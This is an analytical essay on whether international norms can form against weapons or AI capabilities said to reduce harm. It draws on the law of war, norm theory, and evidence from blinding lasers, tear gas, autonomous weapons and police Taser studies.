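# Can a norm form against an AI capability that appears to reduce harm?

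## What a norm against a safer technology would be

Some international norms forbid a weapon or tool that, according to its defenders, does less harm than what people would use instead. The law of war contains two examples. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier dead, but the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids using a laser specifically designed to blind that enemy permanently. Armies may not fire bullets that expand in the body, but police forces around the world routinely do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps to interpret it, explains in *The Use of Weapons and Equipment in Law Enforcement Operations* (2020) that police want these bullets because they are less likely to pass through the person shot and hit somebody behind. In both cases, a rule forbids something that might sometimes spare people. Whether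 a similar rule could form against an AI capability, such as a weapon that picks its own targets or software that searches crowds for wanted faces, depends on what such rules are and what sustains them when somebody presents figures for lives saved.

### Norm, law and habit

Political scientists mostly define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", the definition given in Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). For a disputed technology, this means a shared expectation that actors of a certain kind should not do something, so that those who do it must justify or hide it.

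Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, defines a norm as a sense of "ought", an actor and an action, all of which a community has to share. Without the actor, there is only a moral principle. "Machines should respect human dignity" is a principle because nobody in particular can violate it. "Armies should not field weapons that choose human targets by themselves" would be a norm if enough armies and governments held it, but announcing it would not be enough. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of commercial cyber espionage, which the United States condemned for some time to little effect. A norm began to form only when China, Britain and the other G20 countries signed on.

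Laws and norms often go together, but either can exist without the other. American law forbids streaming pirated films, but in Jurkovich's college dormitory nobody thought less of people who did it. The United States has ratified the convention against torture, yet in a 2016 poll that Jurkovich cites, 63 percent of Americans said torture was often or sometimes justified and only 15 percent said it was never justified. It therefore matters whose norm is in question, since diplomats, officers, engineers and voters may each hold a different one.

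A habit of non-use is also different from a norm. Jurkovich's example of a habit is morning coffee, which most American adults drink, though no one shames those who don't. Armies have stopped issuing crossbows, and a general who brought them back would look foolish but not immoral. It is harder to tell whether a norm explains the non-use of nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, and *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) reviews the rival explanations: fear of retaliation, a moral taboo, concern for civilians, or a pragmatic "tradition" that leaders keep up because breaking it would have consequences. All of these predict the same eighty years of non-use. Non-use by itself is therefore weak evidence of a norm, and it is strongest where the weapon was available and would have helped, and the other side could not have answered in kind.

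### Signs that a norm has formed or is eroding

The most familiar sign of a norm is that those who violate it make excuses. In the 1990s the United States kept landmines in South Korea and repeatedly explained why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink take the explanations as evidence that the United States recognised the emerging norm against mines, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Jurkovich distrusts justification as evidence because governments also give moral reasons for generous acts that no one required of them, such as pledges of aid to Syria, so a researcher who counts moral language will mistake charity for duty. Jurkovich looks instead for whether others shame the violator. For bans the two positions are closer than they appear, because a government that explains why it keeps mines is excusing something others condemn, which already implies the disapproval Jurkovich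 wants to see.

Concealment is another sign of a norm, though armies also hide weapons to surprise the enemy. It is stronger evidence when a developer acknowledges a weapon but hides its effect. The ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that, in the years before the ban, the open technical literature confirmed continuing work on anti-personnel lasers but played down their permanent blinding effect.

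A cancelled programme is better evidence than either, provided that the weapon worked and the state had the funding for it, because the state gave up something it could have had. A state can join a treaty without giving up anything. The Guide to Humanitarian Law reports that 110 states had ratified the laser protocol by July 2024. Doswald-Beck's account suggests that only a few governments had ever been interested in such weapons, so most of the 110 gave up nothing they had planned to buy.

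A norm's erosion shows first in how others respond to a breach. Deitelhoff (2013) describes decay as a process in which people increasingly question a norm's validity, breaches spread, and those whom the norm binds stop denouncing the breaches. Open use that others ignore is therefore a sign of erosion, while a single violation that draws outrage is not. Withdrawal from a treaty, as when North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, is easy to see but rare.

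It is harder to tell whether a widening exception weakens a norm. Finabel (2026), a body through which European armies cooperate, describes state practice and legal writing that seem to make an exception for soldiers who use expanding bullets in "police like" operations. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, find that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims, and to stay robust when challengers dispute only where they apply, so long as the dispute does not become permanent. By that finding, the norm against expanding bullets can survive the exception, because the dispute is over what counts as battle and not over the rule for battle itself. But an exception that keeps growing could leave the rule covering very little even if no one ever attacks it, and the condition that the dispute not become permanent seems to allow for this.

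Scholars do not agree on how to weigh these signs. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, list four indicators from the literature: acceptance in treaties and public speech, the reactions of third parties to violations, compliance, and incorporation into institutions. A norm can do well on one and badly on another, as the torture ban does. The handbook chapter *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that researchers using different measures have often reached competing conclusions about how robust a norm is. A claim that a weapon norm is "strong" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the four indicators its author used.

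### Four claims of lower harm

Defenders of a disputed technology tend to say that it reduces harm, meaning that using it causes less harm than what would be used instead. There are at least four versions of this claim, each about sparing different people.

A defender who calls a technology safer may mean that it hurts its victim less. Doswald-Beck reports that states opposed to any regulation of battlefield lasers argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. This argument holds only if the laser is used on an enemy soldier instead of a bullet. It fails if nobody would have shot the soldier, or if the enemy blinds him and then shoots him.

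Or the defender may mean that fewer bystanders get hit. Police make this case for expanding bullets, which the ICRC says make larger wounds and damage tissue more severely than ordinary full metal jacket bullets. The person shot is hurt worse whether or not anyone else is nearby, but the benefit exists only when there are bystanders to protect.

A third claim is that the weapon ends the conflict sooner. Goddard and Larkin recall that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. Such a bombing would kill the people under it to spare those on both sides who would otherwise have died in later months of fighting. No one can count the deaths in a longer war that never takes place, so the claim can excuse nearly any weapon if the speaker imagines that war as long enough.

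The last claim is that the technology prevents a worse crime. Proponents of "targeted killing" by drone argued that the strikes saved people from terrorist attacks, and police make a similar case for surveillance. The people spared are future victims whom nobody can name. The burden falls on the person killed or, with surveillance, on everyone whose face or messages pass through the system, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The claim relies on a comparison with a forecast of what other people would have done, which is very hard to check afterwards because a prevented attack looks much like one that nobody was going to carry out.

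A new weapon can do less harm with each shot or strike and still do more harm in total, because armies may use it more often. Harm per use is the expected harm each time someone uses a tool, and total harm is harm per use multiplied by the number of uses. If the new weapon does a third as much harm per use as the old one and armies use it four times as often, total harm rises by a third.

A nuclear weapon that kills fewer people per strike could still lead to more deaths overall if it made nuclear war more likely. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos with Minuteman III missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people, and that precise, low-yield weapons might reduce this to as few as 700. They also quote James Cartwright, a retired general who once commanded the US nuclear forces, who considered in 2017 whether precision makes such weapons more usable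 and said, "It could be." If we count only the people whom the strike itself would kill, a strike would have to become more than 4,000 times as likely before expected deaths rose. But retaliation could add millions of deaths, and so could a later war between states that had come to regard nuclear weapons as ordinary. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate for either.

### Contingent and categorical objections

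Someone who opposes nuclear weapons because they kill enormous numbers of civilians has less to object to once the number falls to 700. This objection is contingent, because better technology could remove it. Someone who thinks that no one should use a nuclear weapon of any size has a categorical objection, which is to the kind of act and so remains however much the weapon improves. Goddard and Larkin show that the two objections lead to different forecasts. Precise weapons make nuclear use more likely if concern for civilians has held leaders back, but they should change little if a taboo has.

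People often hold both kinds at once. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum, urged diplomats to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once activated. It argues that such weapons would struggle to tell fighters from civilians who live among them, and that handing life-and-death decisions to a machine is itself wrong. Better sensors and software might answer the first argument, and the memorandum concedes that some commentators expect them to, but they would not answer the second.

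A categorical objection need not be absolute. Most people think killing is wrong in kind but still allow it in self-defence, and scholars of the nuclear taboo disagree about whether a norm that bends when a state's survival is at stake is really a taboo. A claim that a technology reduces harm can therefore be weighed against a categorical objection, but it cannot remove the objection, as it can a contingent one. Campaigners sometimes weaken their case by confusing the two kinds of objection. Goddard and Larkin point out that the movement to abolish nuclear weapons calls them inherently indiscriminate. That sounds categorical, but it allows opponents to reply that the new weapons discriminate quite well.

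### Where the law of war takes up these objections

The rule against unnecessary suffering forbids weapons that injure combatants beyond what a legitimate military aim requires. Because the rule is comparative, people can defend a weapon by claiming that it does less harm than others. A related rule of customary law, which binds states through general practice, makes the comparison explicit. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, armies may use incendiary weapons against people only when it is not feasible to stop them with something less harmful. The ICRC had trouble using the unnecessary suffering rule against lasers. Doswald-Beck recalls that many officials accepted the need to protect civilians but found it hard to believe in limits on the damage done to soldiers in combat, especially when the weapon did not kill.

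Another route is the Martens Clause of the 1899 Hague Convention, which provides that where no treaty covers a case, people remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a separate standard that a weapon can fail or only a guide to interpreting other rules. Either way, it gives a categorical objection some legal basis that doesn't depend on measuring the injuries a weapon causes. It is difficult to apply, however, because someone has to determine what the public conscience holds.

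Diplomats debate these points mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 127 member states as of July 2024. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, and states can add protocols as new weapons appear. CCW members took up autonomous weapons in 2013.

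### Having a capability and using it

A norm may forbid possessing a thing or only using it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep making and storing them, and allowed them to reply in kind if attacked. The later conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (in force since 1997) also ban development, production and stockpiling. The laser protocol falls between these, with an article that forbids states to use or transfer the weapons. An earlier draft of that article also included a ban on production, in square brackets because it was still undecided, but the final version left it out. States have long refrained from using nuclear weapons, but there is no comparable restraint on owning them. *The absence of a taboo on the possession of nuclear weapons* (2010) takes its title from this gap. A 2017 treaty does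 forbid possession, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The choice between a norm against use and a norm against possession matters when a technology is expected to save lives. A norm against use alone leaves the technology available, so in every emergency someone will ask why it can't be used. A norm against possession avoids that argument but requires defining what people may not build. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian study of arms control, calls emerging technologies such as AI "omni-use", meaning that their military, civilian and commercial applications all draw on the same general capabilities. Software that matches a traveller's face to a passport can also search a crowd if it is given a different database. For many AI capabilities, a norm against particular uses may be the only kind that anyone can define clearly, but it is also more vulnerable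 to the next claim that the technology would reduce harm.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such norms hold, but none is sufficient alone. Moral argument can test whether a categorical objection is sound, but a sound objection may not persuade any government. Political theory suggests mechanisms, but the treaty record offers few cases to test them on. Project Ploughshares observes that most bans came only after a weapon's effects had been seen in war, with blinding lasers as the major exception. Survey experiments can change one fact at a time and measure how opinion shifts, but their respondents will never have to make the actual decision. Surveillance tools have a record of everyday use, so researchers can sometimes check whether the number of uses grew as the promised harm per use fell. The talks on autonomous weapons and the limits that AI developers set on their own systems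 are the most directly relevant evidence, but they are also the most recent, so there has been the least time to see what happens when restraint has serious disadvantages.

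## Moral arguments for and against banning the less harmful tool

The law of war lets a navy burn an enemy sailor to death with a laser, but forbids it to use a laser built to blind him permanently. The military lawyer Charles Dunlap pointed out this contrast in *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, an essay for Just Security, a website on national security law. Dunlap thinks the answer to the title's question is obviously no. If he is right, the law seems to ban the less harmful weapon while allowing the more harmful one.

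### The case against a ban

Dunlap mainly criticizes the ICRC's justification for the ban. The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a set of questions and answers from shortly before the 1995 protocol, describes a blinded person as "virtually unable to work or to function independently" and adds that no prosthetic device can replace sight. Dunlap objects that millions of disabled people live productive, happy lives, and that doctors are getting better at treating blindness. A treaty that names a technology relies on the science available when diplomats wrote it.

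In a follow-up for Just Security, Dunlap discusses tear gas, which police may use in many situations but armies may not use in combat. In 1991, when Iraqi soldiers stayed in their trenches to fight, American tanks fitted with plows buried them alive. This was lawful and still would be, but using tear gas to drive them out would now break the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Dunlap also describes an air-dropped mine that closes an airfield for a set period and then neutralises itself. A state that has given up such mines may have to blow up the runway instead, leaving relief flights unable to land there after the war. Dunlap would rather judge effects under the law's general principles, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering and keeping civilian harm in proportion to military gain, than condemn particular technologies.

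International law sometimes allows soldiers to kill an enemy but not to disable him, a puzzle named in Allhoff's *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons* (2016). One of Allhoff's examples is Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a virus that both superpowers once turned into a weapon. It causes high fever and fatigue but kills fewer than 1 percent of those infected. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids making an enemy army ill with it, but bombing that army remains lawful. On blindness, Allhoff cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who reports that people's ratings of their own welfare soon return to about the old level after a serious injury, and that traffic and noise affect welfare far more. That finding may not apply to a blinded conscript in a country with little medical care, but the case against a ban doesn't depend on full recovery, only on most blinded soldiers preferring blindness to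 death.

These examples rest on the general principle that people who may use force ought to choose the less harmful of two tools that would achieve the same legitimate end. The idea is old in the law of war. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, quoted in the ICRC's case file on a 1988 US Army legal memorandum, holds that it is enough in war to disable the enemy's men, and condemns weapons that make their death inevitable. If the principle is right, a ban on the gentler weapon forbids soldiers to do what they ought to do. Blum (2010), in *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"*, writes that "in many cases, the laws of war demand an excessive sacrifice of lives". Blum would give a legal defence to some people who break a rule of war to prevent greater harm, provided that the greater harm would have fallen on people other than their own compatriots and that they had no less harmful option.

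The principle assumes that soldiers will use the gentler tool instead of the harsher one, on the same occasions, and that they will judge those occasions correctly. It also assumes that their choice won't make other people less restrained, and that the two acts differ only in how much harm they do. Defenders of bans dispute each of these assumptions.

### Adding to killing instead of replacing it

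The ICRC expected armies to use blinding lasers in addition to their other weapons. An attacker who fires a laser at a distant soldier cannot tell whether it has worked, so he will fire his rifle as well. The blinded soldier cannot defend himself and is easier to hit. The ICRC predicted just as many deaths as before and many more blind people. An army may also blind its enemies for military advantage rather than out of mercy. Drollette (2014), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a military rationale that blinding a soldier is more useful than killing him, because several comrades have to look after him.

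Dunlap's defence of disabled lives does not answer this reply, because a soldier whom the enemy blinds and then shoots has no later life to enjoy. The law already protects soldiers who are out of the fight, so it could allow the laser and forbid shooting anyone it blinds, but an attacker who cannot tell which soldiers are blind could not follow that rule.

Tear gas is a harder case for defenders of bans because its effects are easy to see. Soldiers who stumble out of a trench choking could surrender, but the gas saves them only if the attackers take prisoners instead of opening fire. A Ukrainian investigation found that Russian troops had used tear gas against Ukrainian soldiers, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Vivdych (2026) writes in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*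 that thirty-five countries and the EU welcomed the report, while Russia's envoy said it rested on a fabricated social media post. Proof that an army used gas does not show that anyone survived because of it, particularly when the army was also using shells and bullets.

A tool that replaces shooting may still kill people. In 2002 Chechen fighters held almost 1,000 hostages in a Moscow theatre, and Russian special forces pumped in a chemical agent, probably a form of fentanyl, that killed 129 of the hostages. Allhoff asks whether this was only an avoidable mistake about how the gas would concentrate near the vents. That may be so, but a tool's average harm per use depends on how people actually use it, including their mistakes, and a designer's estimate usually assumes competent use.

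### More uses, each less harmful

People might use a new weapon more often than the old one because it is cheap to fire. A shot from the US Navy's laser costs 59 cents, according to the press report that Dunlap discusses. A commander or politician who is reluctant to kill may also be willing to stun, and critics of armed drones raise a similar worry about strikes that put no pilot at risk. The ICRC adds that lasers are easy to use, since at a distance of one kilometre a soldier could sweep a beam half a metre wide across a battlefield or a group of civilians.

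Extra use can cancel the benefit of a less harmful tool. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old tool does 10 units of harm per use and people use it 100 times a year, for a total of 1,000 units. A new tool does 4 units of harm per use, so if all 100 uses switch, total harm falls to 400. If people also use the new tool 150 more times a year because it is less harmful, those extra uses add 600 units and bring the total back to 1,000.

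In general, let H be the harm per use of the old tool and h that of the new one. Let N be the number of old uses that switch and E the number of extra uses. Then:

gain = N(H − h) − Eh

The gain is zero when E = N(H − h)/h. If the new weapon replaces every old use, total use can grow by a factor of H/h before the advantage disappears, which in the example is 10/4, or 2.5. If it replaces only half of the old uses, 75 extra uses cancel the gain. If soldiers fire the new weapon in addition to the old one, as the ICRC expected with lasers, N is zero and every use of the new weapon adds to the harm.

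A ban does not necessarily return people to their earlier behaviour, so fast growth in use is not a complete argument for one. Suppose the new tool has led to 200 uses beyond the original 100, and each of the 300 does 4 units of harm, for a total of 1,200. If the government bans the tool and the original users go back to the old one, the total harm depends on what happens to the 200 extra uses.

| What people do after the ban | Uses of the old tool | Total harm |
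|---|---|---|
| Stop all 200 extra uses and 40 of the original 100 | 60 | 600 |
| Stop all 200 extra uses | 100 | 1,000 |
| Continue 20 of the extra uses with the old tool | 120 | 1,200 |
| Continue all 200 with the old tool | 300 | 3,000 |

When all the original uses return to the old tool and R of the extra uses continue with it, the ban lowers total harm only if (N + E)h is greater than (N + R)H. In the example, the ban no longer lowers harm once one in ten of the extra uses continues. A ban therefore works best when people used the new tool only because it was easy, and worst when they have come to see the extra uses as necessary. Some defenders of bans hope for the outcome in the top row of the table, where states forced to choose between killing and staying at home more often stay at home. Allhoff doubts this will happen, because states have historically been "only too willing to kill".

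The formula leaves out any good the extra uses do, such as stopping an attacker whom nobody would otherwise have confronted. It also assumes that blindness, death and pain can be measured on one scale, which people who disagree about blinding lasers would not accept from each other.

### Precedents and simple lines

An exception for a less harmful weapon could make later exceptions easier to win, even for much more harmful weapons. The argument is most familiar from debates about torture, where opponents say that a government that permits torture to stop a ticking bomb will soon use it in ordinary cases. Blum retells a story about the 1978 kidnapping and death of Aldo Moro, a former Italian prime minister. The police had caught one of the kidnappers, and General Dalla Chiesa reportedly refused to have him tortured because Italy could survive the loss of Moro but not the introduction of torture.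 The general was concerned about what citizens could expect of a state that tortured people, as well as how many people the police would torture.

Blum answers that refusing every exception also has victims, the people whom a justified exception would have saved. The law of war already relies on judgement in many places, for example when it permits attacks that will foreseeably kill some civilians. But Blum concedes that a state at war has more reason to stretch an exception than an ordinary criminal defendant does, because it gains by hurting its enemy. Blum believes that careful drafting could limit this abuse, but admits to having no empirical proof.

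Dunlap replies that law can also lose its legitimacy when soldiers find that it bars technologies that would save lives. Dunlap also argues that bans disarm only the law-abiding, and points to the improvised bombs that have killed more than 2,500 Americans despite the treaty against landmines. Those bombings are evidence about insurgents, whom no one expected to follow the treaty, and not about how many mines the states that joined would have laid without it.

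Defenders of bans also argue that a simple rule is easier to follow than one that depends on judgement. A soldier can obey "no gas" without estimating anything. Under Dunlap's preferred approach, someone in one of the fighting armies has to decide in the middle of a battle whether gas would cause less suffering than the alternatives. Blum lists what can go wrong with such a forecast, from a change in the weather to faulty munitions. A simple rule will be wrong in some cases, but it may still lead to better results on average than case-by-case judgements.

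Blum's evidence against flat rules comes from the West Bank, where Israeli soldiers used to have a local resident call on a wanted man to surrender before they arrested him by force. The army argued that this protected bystanders. According to Blum, hundreds of uses led to one civilian casualty. After Israel's High Court had ruled against the practice, casualty reports for 2007 listed nineteen people who were not the intended targets of arrest. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because it does not adjust for how many arrests the army made or how dangerous they were. The case also supports the fear of precedents. Israeli units had widely used Palestinian civilians as human shields before the army drew up the milder procedure, and Blum thinks this history influenced the court.

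Blum would make the rule-breaker bear the risk of uncertainty, so that an officer who breaks a rule to save lives has a defence only if it was reasonable to expect the act to work. This approach suits decisions made on the spot better than it suits weapons, which have to be obtained in advance. An army that wants a laser rifle for the rare justified case has to buy it, issue it and train soldiers to use it, and those soldiers will then also have it when its use is not justified. That makes a simple rule more valuable for weapons than for most wartime conduct.

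Evidence can still challenge the line, however. Waxman (2010), responding to Blum in the *YJIL Online Symposium*, points out that the law of war is "a giant exercise of lesser-evil judgment", since it accepts the risk of a longer war in return for some protection during it. Anyone who defends a ban on these grounds is claiming that it leads to better results on average, and would have to give up that defense if it didn't.

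### Killing by machine and human dignity

Some people would keep a ban even if every argument about results went against it, because they think the act wrongs its victim. Blum suggests testing whether an objection is of this kind by imagining a gas that only puts soldiers to sleep. Anyone who would accept that gas objects to the effects of poison gas, not to gas as such. Opposition to blinding lasers also seems to be about effects, since the protocol covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, not those that dazzle temporarily.

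Autonomous weapons are a better candidate for a categorical objection. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for objections that would still hold even if such weapons won a just war with the fewest possible casualties among civilians and soldiers on both sides. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who draws on Thomas Nagel's writing about war. Sparrow argues that to kill an enemy justly, a person has to stand in some relation to the enemy as another person and recognise what makes them a legitimate target. A machine can detect a rifle or a uniform, but it cannot appreciate why either should count as a reason to kill. So when a machine selects a target, nobody has decided that this particular person should die, which Sparrow says treats the enemy "like vermin".

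Much of ordinary warfare seems to fail the same test. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates, and a sailor launches a cruise missile at a building hundreds of miles away. They never see the people they kill, may be unsure who they are, and have no normal relationship with them. Most people accept these weapons, so the lack of a personal relationship cannot be what makes killing by machine especially wrong. Skerker and colleagues also consider the objection that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, and observe that it cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed out of hatred or revenge, that would count in favour of the machine.

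Skerker and colleagues think a difference remains because of the rights soldiers give up. On their account, soldiers normally do no wrong by killing enemy soldiers because each side has ceded to the other its right not to be attacked. People can cede this right only to someone who can bear duties in return, which requires understanding what a human life is worth. A machine lacks that understanding, so nobody can have ceded the right to it. A commander cannot pass the permission on to a machine either, because it was given to the commander personally, just as a tax accountant may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm. A missile that a person aims at a distant target does not raise this problem, because the person does the targeting.

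This answers the objection about distance, but the answer depends heavily on what "targeting" means. A commander might send an autonomous weapon into a small area at a set time to destroy anything that looks like a tank. Whether the commander or the machine has targeted the crew inside is unclear, and the less discretion the machine has, the more it resembles the missile. The argument also assumes that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other, which many philosophers deny. It leaves open whether the alleged wrong outweighs the lives that such weapons might save, and one of its authors does not find death by robot worse than death at the hands of a terrorist. Surveys could measure how many other people share the aversion.

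Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, reaches a related conclusion without relying on dignity. The law of war allows soldiers on an unjust side to kill, largely because soldiers are often misled or coerced and have little time to think. None of these excuses applies to a robot, so a machine that obeyed the law perfectly could still kill people who had a moral right to live, with no good reason for the law to permit it. Eggert considers the objection that the machine is only a weapon and that the people who deploy it may be as misled as any soldier, and replies that a law suited to human conduct does not automatically suit machines. This reply shows that the permission needs a new justification, but not that none exists. In Eggert's favor, someone who programs or deploys a weapon from a headquarters usually has more time to think than a soldier under fire, and so has less of an excuse.

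Blum also describes "threshold" moralists, who hold categorical objections but would abandon an absolute rule once the consequences of keeping it became extreme. The philosopher Michael Walzer sets that threshold at the threatened annihilation of a country, and others set it lower. Threshold moralists too need to estimate how much harm the forbidden tool would prevent, so that they can tell whether a case has passed the threshold.

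### How use changed when police got Tasers

Whether a less harmful tool reduces total harm has to be measured, because it depends on how much more people use the new tool and what they stop using. Researchers have measured both for the Taser, which police adopted partly as an alternative to the gun. It stuns a person with an electric current, usually with little lasting injury, though more than 200 people have died after a shock.

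*The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in England in which officers used force of all kinds, from restraint and handcuffing to CS spray, 48 percent more often when they carried Tasers. Officers fired the Tasers only twice in the whole year, according to Cambridge Network's *Carrying Tasers increases police use of force, study finds*. The researchers suspect that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive, and in the University of Cambridge account of the trial they suggest that officers keep Tasers out of view. Counting how often people use a new tool can therefore miss some of its effect on how they use other methods.

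It can also miss uses that leave no physical evidence, such as threats. *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force*, based on observation and interviews in three American police departments, describes officers who threaten suspects with the Taser to make them comply. The same officers said that having a Taser let them hold back from firing their guns.

Chicago's records do not support this. In March 2010, the city's police department issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) compared patrol officers with sergeants, who already had Tasers, and found no significant fall in the use of firearms. Their 2019 paper, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, reached the same result. During the first two and a half years, the new Tasers raised the total number of incidents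 in which patrol officers used force by about 10 percent, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Injuries to officers fell, but injuries to civilians did not change significantly, either per incident or in total.

The illustrative calculation assumed that the new tool did 60 percent less harm per use, so use would have to rise by 150 percent to cancel the gain. A rise of 10 percent, or even 48 percent, is far below that. But if civilians in Chicago were no less likely to get hurt in each incident, there was no reduction in harm to offset the extra uses, and any increase in force left them worse off. Because police work differs from war, we cannot infer from these figures what an army would do with tear gas or a laser. The response to a new tool can also change. Chicago retrained its officers in late 2012, when it bought a new model of Taser, and from then on the estimated effect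 of giving Tasers to patrol officers was a 14 percent fall in the use of force. Ba and Grogger could not establish whether the retraining was the cause, because patrol officers and sergeants all went through it at the same time.

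## Theories of why weapon norms form and last

Governments do not adopt a ban just because the moral argument for it is sound. Scholars who study weapons bans disagree about whether moral ideas make much difference or whether states mostly give up weapons they did not want anyway. If only usefulness counts, a weapon that works well and also spares lives should be almost impossible to ban, but states might give up even that weapon if moral ideas influence them independently.

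### Usefulness

Morton Royse, who published a book on aerial bombardment in 1928, held that the more effective a weapon is, the less states tend to restrict it. By this rule, a claim that a weapon reduces harm makes little difference by itself, because armies keep or give up weapons according to whether they win battles.

A weapon can be more useful because it spares people, though. A government that loses support whenever it kills bystanders may not attack some targets until it has a more precise weapon. Royse's rule then implies that the more precise weapon will be harder to ban because it does less harm per use.

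The rule does not specify whose interests count. The international relations scholars Sarah Percy and Neil Renic point out in a 2025 *International Affairs* article that states can also support a ban on a promising weapon because they expect their rivals to benefit more from it. In 1907, for example, Britain wanted to extend a ban on bombing from the air because it feared aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy.

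In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the legal scholar Watts reviews attempts to regulate weapons from poison to nuclear bombs. Watts argues that a weapon's effectiveness may be the most important trait in determining whether states will accept a rule, but that five other traits also matter.

| Trait | Effect on a proposed rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
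| Effectiveness | States keep weapons that win wars or reach enemies whom other weapons can't | States limited incendiary weapons near civilians but kept them for use against dug-in soldiers |
| Novelty | Mixed: officers distrust unfamiliar weapons, but many early rules have failed | Repeated attempts to ban submarines failed |
| Deployment | Armies resist giving up weapons they already have | Few armies had biological weapons when diplomats banned their use in 1925 |
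| Medical compatibility | States more readily ban weapons whose wounds field hospitals can't treat | Fragments that X-rays do not detect |
| Disruptiveness | Bans on weapons that upset the military order tend to fail | The medieval church's ban on the crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles |
| Notoriety | Public disgust makes a ban easier | Landmines, after decades of campaigning |

Watts presents these as tendencies and concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more. Landmines were effective and armies had huge stocks of them, but many states still gave them up. States may also refuse to ban a weapon but accept limits on its use.

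If Watts is right about medical compatibility, states may find it easier to ban a less harmful weapon that maims than one that kills in familiar ways. Blindness may be better than death, but military surgeons know how to treat bullet wounds and cannot restore a blinded soldier's sight.

### How campaigners change what states want

Other scholars think campaigners can persuade states to give up weapons they would otherwise have kept. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle of norms that begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people who draw attention to a problem and try to win over the first governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and then helped found what became the ICRC. If enough states agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly, as other governments join to look respectable or avoid standing out. Eventually people may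 take the norm so much for granted that they stop debating it.

A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have accepted it. By May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and by the end of the year more than 120 had signed the treaty. Which states join also matters. Britain and France both produced mines, and Finnemore and Sikkink think the two countries' decision to support the ban in mid-1997 could have helped it spread.

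On this account, the claim that a weapon reduces harm should be most damaging to a campaign before the tipping point, while campaigners are still trying to persuade governments on the merits. A government that joins later for the sake of its reputation has less reason to ask whether mines save its soldiers' lives.

Finnemore and Sikkink also cite research by Margaret Keck and Sikkink, which found that campaigns are particularly persuasive across cultures when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and when few steps separate the cause from the harm. A mine that blows off a farmer's foot fits this description. The argument about total harm does not, because even if precision does lead leaders to attack more often, nobody can identify a particular victim and show that they would have been spared if the weapon had been less precise. Campaigners against a safer weapon therefore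 lack their most persuasive kind of evidence.

Advocates of a ban can win support by tying a new technology to one that people already condemn, which the political scientist Richard Price calls grafting. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, Price found that the older prohibition on poison helped sustain the ban on chemical weapons. If people accept that a new gas is a kind of poison, evidence that it is a mild one may not change their minds.

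Defenders of a weapon can also use grafting. In the 1960s the American government called its new tear gases "riot control agents", which associated them with policing instead of the trenches of the First World War. Opponents and defenders therefore compete over which comparison people accept. If this theory is right, a claim that a technology reduces harm should fare worst when the technology closely resembles something forbidden and has no accepted counterpart.

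### Taboos

An established taboo might stop people from even claiming that a weapon reduces harm. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, start from cases where a state did not use a banned or stigmatised weapon it had, even though using it would have brought an advantage and the state did not fear retaliation in kind. In the Second World War, for example, the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, although it would have been very effective there. Fear of retaliation also does not explain why governments dreaded gas more than incendiary bombing. Price and Tannenwald conclude that leaders had come to see gas as a separate and unacceptable kind of weapon, and that this stigma had helped keep armies from preparing to use it.

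Price and Tannenwald also trace how people defended gas. When Germany released chlorine in the First World War, it argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. In US Senate hearings on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that the treaty would make soldiers bayonet and machine-gun enemies whom they could have blinded "for an hour or so" and disarmed. Iraq did not admit to using gas against Iran until the last year of their war in the 1980s, and then cited its right to protect its territory rather than claiming that gas was humane. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger.

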